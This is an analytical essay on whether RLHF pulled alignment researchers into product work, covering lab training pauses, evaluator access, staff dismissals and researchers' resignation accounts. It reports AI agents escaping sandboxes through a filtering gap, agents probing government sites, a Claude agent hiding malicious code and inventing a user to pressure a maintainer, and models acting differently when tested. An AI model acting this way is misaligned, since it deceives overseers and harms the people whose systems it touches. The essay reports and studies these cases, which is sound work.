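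Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's general principles for assessors included time for the company to fix problems before anyone published them. This is normal practice for security flaws, where early publication helps attackers. It makes less sense for a finding that a company's safety tests are weak, since the public might reasonably want to know that before the company has fixed them.

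### Did RLHF open the door?

Hardly any of this access follows from RLHF's commercial success. METR and Apollo are useful to companies because they can test for dangerous abilities and deception, and because a company can't credibly certify itself. Evaluators don't need experience tuning chatbots to do this testing.

Security incidents explain the timing better. In July 2026, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. NPR traces both Altman's promise and Anthropic's plan for a similar programme to the alarm that followed. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the same incident to argue for access during training. It points out that the problem arose long before there was a finished model to test, so the usual check just before release couldn't have caught it.

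Government pressure helped too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cited the company's own earlier promise and the September White House accord, in which companies agreed to work with outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI also presented its four agreements as a way to meet the accord.

RLHF may have indirectly helped alignment researchers get access to models through personal connections. The team that became METR, then part of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center, tested GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early models since that launch. A group with no connection to the company might not have got access so soon. But Christiano left OpenAI a year before InstructGPT became its default, so his colleagues' trust in him explains the access at least as well as the money RLHF later made.

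Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Transluce will give the committee its full, unredacted findings, so he will read evidence that the public can't. His standing surely owes something to RLHF, but he has also done theoretical and government work, and it is hard to say how much weight the foundation gave to each.

### OpenAI's two pauses

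OpenAI halted some of its frontier training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported the first pause on 18 August, after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI moved resources towards safety at the same time.

The second pause followed an escape on 20 September, when an agent working on an information retrieval task found a gap in the filtering of internet address lookups and used it to reach a public chatbot. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, says that OpenAI's alignment monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that the alarm reached human reviewers three minutes later. OpenAI announced on 25 September that it had stopped training and evaluating its latest models. It resumed both on 1 October.

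Reporters disagreed about which security failure led OpenAI to pause training. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, placed the decision a few hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) cited the incident report, which ties the pause to the separate escape on 20 September. The second account is more convincing because OpenAI later dated the pause from that day.

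Alignment staff did contribute, because a monitoring system of the kind they build caught the escape. That is a form of influence, probably the most useful one, but it doesn't fit the third and fourth links of the chain, since nobody has reported that alignment staff had to bargain for the pause or threatened to leave if it didn't happen.

Capability testing presumably also influenced OpenAI's September announcement, whose title refers to "cyber-critical capabilities". On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* had classified its new model as the first to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability, at which OpenAI's own rules require stronger safeguards. An escape by a model in that class is much more alarming than the same escape by a weak one.

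In the September incident, the agent escaped even though the reward in its training run already penalised escapes of this kind. OpenAI said it would abandon the run and start a new one with more alignment measures. The company now urgently needed alignment researchers because behavioural training had failed to control an agent. This counts against the defenders, whose argument rests on the success of such training in pleasing customers.

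Anthropic also had three escapes that summer, found in a review of more than 141,000 runs of its hacking tests. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic responded by moving about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability. That is nearly four times the number of safety researchers listed for Anthropic in the 2025 headcount, and critics describe movement in the opposite direction. Some of the 150 probably do reliability work that has little to do with alignment, and 北京商报 doesn't say how long they will stay.

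### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

Amodei's decision to delay a frontier model is better evidence of alignment researchers' influence than either OpenAI pause, because he is an alignment researcher himself. He co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced modern RLHF. He could delay the model because he runs the company that has it, and the company can afford such a model because it sells chatbots tuned by methods descended from his own.

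Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in large part because they thought its leaders didn't take safety seriously enough, and they left before RLHF had earned OpenAI much money. Commercial success gave them the means to act on views they already held. A chatbot tuned only on demonstrations might have given them much the same means, though perhaps with less revenue.

The gain is also modest. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the six-week training delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5–7% of its length. A delay to one training run was unlikely to delay the whole field by as much, because Anthropic continues smaller-scale research in the meantime and competitors keep working. Christiano guessed that ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, so Anthropic would need about three such delays to offset even his low estimate.

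### Researchers who are hard to replace

The best recent evidence that researchers could bargain with their employers comes from staff who organised. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes a small group of elite researchers at OpenAI and other companies who openly criticised their employers and sometimes got their way. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had attacked. That sum is two and a half times the Superalignment grants. OpenAI also supported a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, an auditing bill in California. Staff say they helped bring about this change.

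Their power comes from how costly they are to lose. Suppose a researcher will resign with probability p if the company refuses a demand, that replacing the researcher would cost L, and that giving in would cost C. The company does better to give in if

$$p \times L > C$$

If the chance of a resignation is 10% and the loss would be $300 million, the company should accept any demand that costs it less than $30 million. If the loss would be only $2 million, that limit falls to $200,000. These figures are invented, but Curi reports pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars for the most sought-after researchers, so a $300 million loss is plausible.

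This gives the defenders an argument they rarely spell out. An alignment researcher who can improve the next product has a larger L than a theorist whose work no product uses. Product-adjacent work could therefore give researchers influence that interpretability or theory would not, even if it did nothing for the harder problem.

But the same formula applies to everyone the company can't easily replace. Curi attributes the leverage to a shortage of people who can build better models, so a pretraining expert who worries about AI has as much of it as an RLHF expert. Nothing in her account suggests that the researchers who changed OpenAI's policy were mainly alignment researchers, let alone people who owed their standing to work on human feedback. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition in favour of slowing down. That exceeds the 2025 headcount for the whole technical safety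 field, so most of the signatures must have come from people outside that field.

How much the staff achieved is also uncertain. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company ultimately bases its positions on what it sees in its own technology and how fast the capabilities are advancing. Curi's sources add that executives had adapted to a political backlash, and that the companies preferred to shape regulation once some of it looked inevitable. An OpenAI investor, however, told her that chief executives must take safety seriously to keep their best researchers. Any of these could explain the support for the two bills, and all may be partly right. The cancelled donation is clearer evidence of staff influence, because the criticism was public and aimed at that particular group, although Curi quotes no explanation from Brockman.

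### Three dismissals

OpenAI showed the limits of this leverage in early October 2026, when it fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and called this a breach of trust. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The three dispute this. They accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, the Associated Press reported. Korbak believed the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, and he answered that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

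Outsiders can't settle which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. Both could be partly true if the researchers broke a rule that the company would have enforced less strictly against someone else. Whatever the reason, OpenAI was willing to lose three safety researchers during a public argument about safety. In terms of the formula, it judged either that L was small for these three or that keeping them would be worse for the company than replacing them. Their position as alignment researchers did not protect them, even though the company depends on post-training.

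The dismissals may also make the access OpenAI granted a month later less useful. Assessors learn a lot from employees who tell them where to look, and under Apollo's terms, unapproved conversations already go through the company. Employees who have just seen three colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute involving METR have an obvious reason to tell assessors less.

### Whose influence?

Anthropic's founders and most of its early employees came from the safety community, and it now makes some of the most capable models in the world, so it looks like the defenders' best example. But Nolan found that several prominent people in that community had broken with the company by the time it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told her that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". More than 100 people protested outside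 its headquarters on the first day of trading because they wanted a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human involvement. They included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September.

Former employees also told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. It now has more than 5,000 staff, so even a generous estimate of 120 people for the alignment science team would be only about 2% of the total. Revenue from Claude pays for a larger alignment team than the founders could have expected in 2021, but also for far more employees who joined for other reasons.

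Anthropic replies that it has tried to create a "race to the top", in which a careful company succeeds commercially and others have to compete with it on safety. The agreements with outside evaluators are some evidence for this, because Altman made his promise in response to Anthropic's, and OpenAI then delivered a weaker version of it. But a researcher like Coxon, who thinks the main danger is the speed of development, would count Anthropic's commercial success as part of the problem. Such researchers would value influence inside a leading company only if it slowed the company down, and so far Anthropic has chosen only one delay that no incident forced, which lasted two or three days.

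## What researchers say in surveys and in their own accounts

Several researchers who joined or left AI companies in 2025 and 2026 published their reasons. They wrote mostly about competition between companies, AI systems that improve themselves, and the influence they hoped to have, and they barely mentioned RLHF.

### Joining Anthropic with misgivings

Joe Carlsmith gave an unusually full account of joining Anthropic in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). He had studied AI risk for nearly seven years at the foundation Open Philanthropy and was leaving to help design Claude's character.

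His main reason was that this might be the best way he could help the arrival of advanced AI go well. He wasn't confident of that, but thought it plausible enough to try. He especially wanted to work on the document that sets out how Claude should behave, often called a model spec or constitution, and to prepare it for increasingly superhuman models. He also wanted to see first-hand the pressures he had been writing about, and to work with the people most likely to put alignment methods into practice.

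Carlsmith himself raised an objection to the job. Most of the danger from misaligned AI may come from systems that disobey their spec, and a better spec would do little about that, since it is already easy to write an instruction not to take over the world. He had some sympathy with this argument, but answered that a model could also do great harm while obeying its spec, much as King Midas suffered from getting exactly what he asked for. A lot of behaviour also falls between obedience and open defiance. He also expected a spec's contents to affect other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power.

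Carlsmith's job is hard to place in the argument over RLHF. It is close to product work because the spec shapes the next Claude, and his objection resembles the critics' complaint about behavioural training, that specifying good behaviour is the easier part of the problem. But he took the job with much more capable systems in mind. He also came from a foundation, so his move didn't take an engineer from an alignment team, though it probably meant less independent writing from him.

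Carlsmith then considered the general case against safety-minded people joining AI companies, starting with the charge that Anthropic does more harm than good by intensifying the race. He thought the company was probably good for the world on balance. A leading company can study alignment on the best models, publish evidence of alarming behaviour and support regulation, and he considered Anthropic unusually likely to do so. He felt worse about the industry when he imagined it without Anthropic. But he noted that this comparison also depends on what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. If many of them would have done good safety research elsewhere, a world without Anthropic looks better than it first appears.

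Some people think the priority should be to restrain AI development, ideally through an enforceable global agreement, and that this is best done from outside the AI companies because they will resist it. Carlsmith agreed that restraint was extremely important, but replied that most forms of it give people more time for safety research, which somebody still has to do. He added that people inside a company can promote restraint too, for instance by getting the company to share evidence of danger.

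Carlsmith's answer about the concentration of talent is his least satisfying. Anthropic may already employ too many of the field's best people, which could encourage groupthink, make researchers reluctant to criticise the company and leave the field overexposed to one organisation's mistakes. Carlsmith called this a real concern and accepted that he was adding to it, but said Anthropic was a notably better place to do the work he wanted to do. Anyone else in his position could reason the same way. Each person compares how useful they would be in two jobs, and one more move does too little harm to change the answer, so the concentration can keep growing even if everyone involved regrets it.

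After negotiating over his freedom to speak, he needed Anthropic's approval only to publish about his own work there. He could write anything else as his personal opinion, as long as he kept the communications staff informally updated. He admitted that social pressure and confidential information might still restrict him, and that the company's culture might change his mind. To limit the influence of money, he planned to manage his finances so that he would be comfortable if he left or if his Anthropic equity lost value.

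One reader of the LessWrong version of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why Carlsmith was comfortable taking equity at all. The reader argued that someone who evaluates Claude's character shouldn't stand to lose huge sums by concluding that further training or deployment is unsafe. Carlsmith's precautions don't fully meet this objection, because they make the loss easier to bear but don't remove it.

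Carlsmith didn't want his move to Anthropic to be taken as an endorsement. He thought technology like Anthropic's had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. The only viable justification he saw for trying to build it was that someone else otherwise would. Like the similar defence of RLHF, this argument depends on how soon others would have done the work. One commenter thought his post read like a full justification for *not* working at Anthropic. Another replied that Carlsmith had weighed the objections differently.

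### Leaving Anthropic

Joe Benton shared many of these fears but made the opposite choice. He left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 and soon announced that he would join METR. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) begins with the companies' race to build systems that can improve themselves. Benton thought that AI agents smarter than any human might exist within a couple of years, that their aims might differ from their overseers' aims, and that humanity might not survive.

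He then blamed competition, which he said pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety because falling behind costs too much. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a safety measure would prevent 10 units of expected harm, only 2 of which would fall on the company, and the delay would cost the company 3 units in business lost to rivals. The company would skip the measure, even though the world would be better off with it. If every rival had to take the same measure, nobody would gain ground, the cost to each might drop to 1, and the company would accept.

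Benton thought that even holding AI progress to its current pace could be a win, but companies that agreed among themselves to hold back would risk antitrust liability. He also doubted that the political will could be found while outsiders couldn't see what was happening. A company might lose control of its systems without the public knowing, so he wanted mandatory disclosure, stricter reporting of incidents and independent checks. He was joining METR partly to show that such checks are possible.

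Benton's reasoning about incentives is convincing, but he gave no budget figures and no example of a project at Anthropic that competition had displaced. He also did not complain that his team had moved towards product work. On his account, RLHF is at most an indirect cause of the problem, since companies would have reason to race however they tuned their models. RLHF matters more if Oliver Habryka was right that ChatGPT owed its success to it and drew more companies into the race.

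Benton also described colleagues who felt trapped. They worried that they might be taking part in enormous harm, but also that less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped. Staying at a company is therefore poor evidence that someone approves of it.

He had meant to explain his decision at some point, and Jacob Coxon's resignation prompted him to do so. Coxon, who said he had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused the two companies of focusing on beating each other, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his central charge, that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

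Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his equity would have vested, so he no longer had anything to gain from talking up Anthropic's value. That makes his sincerity hard to doubt, though his forecast could still be wrong. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reports that he worked on pretraining, so he is not an example of an alignment researcher whom RLHF drew into product work.

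Coxon's announcement had more than 115 million views by the next day. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, observed that others had already given some form of the same warning. The size of the audience is a poor measure of how much new evidence Coxon brought.

### Christiano on high scores

In November 2026, Paul Christiano gave three lectures in Toronto at the invitation of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that the two men described RLHF as a "temporary band-aid, not a cure". They reasoned that training gives an AI system an incentive to get a high score, which is different from teaching it to help people. Field attributed the phrase to both men, so it may have been Hinton's.

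Christiano's example was a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a Claude agent submitted malicious code to a software project. When a human maintainer stood in the way, the agent hid what it had done and invented a supportive user to pressure him. Christiano also warned that AI systems can recognise when someone is testing them. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports him as saying that they already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator is looking for. This is a serious problem for any method that relies on judging behaviour, because raters may see only what the system chooses to show them.

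None of this amounts to a reversal. When Christiano defended RLHF in 2023, he already expected simple versions of it to run into trouble. Someone can call a method a stopgap and still think it was worth developing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thought Christiano was describing much the same world he might have described in 2016, apart from the timing.

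Christiano now sees the danger as more immediate than he once did. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), he wrote that developers use reinforcement learning to train AI agents to get as much reward as possible. It had long seemed possible that this would lead agents to undermine human control, seek power and cover their tracks, and he thought recent incidents suggested that the problem was no longer just theoretical.

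Christiano's warning applies beyond RLHF, because agents can also learn to cheat automatic checks that involve no human rater. He would have had much the same reason to worry if companies had never used human feedback but had trained agents heavily on automatic rewards.

His risk estimates are harder to compare. In September he gave a 4% chance of catastrophic loss of control within a year and 15% within three years, and said the numbers were subjective. In an interview published in November, he put the one-year risk of AI taking over nearer to 10% than to 1% (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). As a ratio, 4% is also closer to 10%, so he may not have changed his mind about the coming year. The three-year figures are further apart. *Driverless* (Wells 2026) quotes him calling a takeover "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. That is consistent with an overall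 risk of 15% only if he thought full-speed development was at most 30% likely; otherwise he had become more pessimistic in two months.

According to Patel's summary of the interview, Christiano also thought that better graders and fixes for reward hacking should help for the next few generations of models, but he gave no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. He hoped that AI systems would work out a solution themselves. Carlsmith had reached a similar position a year earlier, when he described the best available plan as getting lucky or getting AI to solve the problem. Both expect a lot from AI systems that people will have trained largely by rewarding their behaviour.

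### Who writes, and who stays quiet

These accounts come from people with quite different things to gain or lose.

| | Move | Main reason given | Personal stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, November 2025 | Best chance to help, by shaping Claude's character | Anthropic equity |
| Benton | Anthropic's safety team to METR, 2026 | Competition starves safety, and outsiders can't see it | A new job at the kind of organisation he recommends |
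| Coxon | Left Anthropic's pretraining team, September 2026 | The race to self-improving AI | Gave up equity that had not vested |
| Christiano | Joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, September 2026 | OpenAI could reduce the risk considerably if it rises to the occasion | A director's duties; no OpenAI equity |

People who leave in protest are much more likely to publish their reasons than people who stay. Suppose a company has 200 safety researchers, 20 of whom resign over safety. If half of those 20 publish an explanation and 5% of the 180 who stay publish a defence, readers will see ten critical accounts and nine favourable ones, although 90% of the researchers stayed.

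Readers of resignation letters also tend to infer motives that the letters don't state. When Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards work at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026, he wrote that the world faced a series of interconnected crises, of which AI was only one. NE Herald's *'World in peril'* (2026) reports that many commentators nevertheless thought he had likely left because of compromises on safety.

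Some people who stay do speak frankly. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, Benton's former manager at Anthropic, wrote under his forum name that most current language models are "pretty well aligned". He thought it was a close call whether he would rather trust the considered values of one Claude model or those of an average person, but he was still very worried about future models. After Coxon resigned, Anthropic's alignment lead also admitted that the company had no clear solution for aligning superintelligence, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026).

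Hubinger's view partly supports both sides of the dispute over RLHF. Companies have apparently become good at making current models behave, but Hubinger, who works at one of them, doesn't think this settles the harder problem. His views and Benton's are not independent, however, since Hubinger thanked Benton for comments on his post, and Benton cited Hubinger's estimate that the chance of AI killing everyone is above 10%.

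Legal agreements can keep researchers from criticising a former employer for years. Christiano confirmed under his September announcement that he had signed OpenAI's standard departure agreement, with its promise not to disparage the company, and that he had never discussed this publicly. He was presumably bound by it when he defended RLHF in 2023. This is a reason not to read much into the absence of criticism of OpenAI, but it doesn't undermine the technical arguments in his defence, which readers can judge for themselves.

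In the same discussion, a commenter who had also been affiliated with OpenAI came closest to the critics' case, arguing that the most important lesson of the past decade was how AI companies had "captured" AI safety and what it would have taken to prevent that. Another participant saw room for a division of labour, with some people giving up their public voice to talk sense to powerful institutions while others stayed independent. Neither singled out RLHF as the means of capture.

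RLHF's absence from these accounts could mean that it had little effect on people's careers, or that researchers now take it for granted because it has been part of ordinary work at AI companies for years. Accounts from alignment researchers who gradually moved into post-training without a dispute would help most, but these researchers had no resignation to explain, and most had no reason to write publicly about the change.

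### What surveys add

AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers in early 2024. Only around one in ten agreed that current research was on track to solve alignment before AGI arrives. Most disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work that might also advance capabilities.

Few respondents supported a strict rule against such work. Such a rule would have excluded RLHF from the start. Carlsmith likewise thought parts of the community had once been too scrupulous about not speeding up AI, though he saw arguments on both sides. But the respondents were volunteers, and some had presumably entered the field after RLHF succeeded, so we can't tell from their answers whether its success changed the field's attitude or attracted people who already held these views.

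In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked 53 specialists to rate 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security. For each area, they judged whether solving its main problems would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm, and whether about $10 million of extra funding over two years would bring measurable progress. Testing for dangerous capabilities, forecasting what future models will be able to do, and monitoring AI agents ranked especially high, and research on how AI systems interact with one another also ranked high.

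The leading companies had published a different mix of research. Far more of their safety papers from 2022 to mid-2024 were about human feedback than about safety evaluations, and none were about multi-agent safety. Timing may explain part of the gap, because agents were much less capable in 2022 than when the specialists answered. The survey also covered twice as many areas as it had respondents, so small differences in rank mean little.

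The wording of the funding question makes the comparison even harder. The specialists were judging where extra money would help, which depends on how much others already spend. Someone who thinks human feedback is valuable could reasonably rate it low because companies will pay for it anyway.
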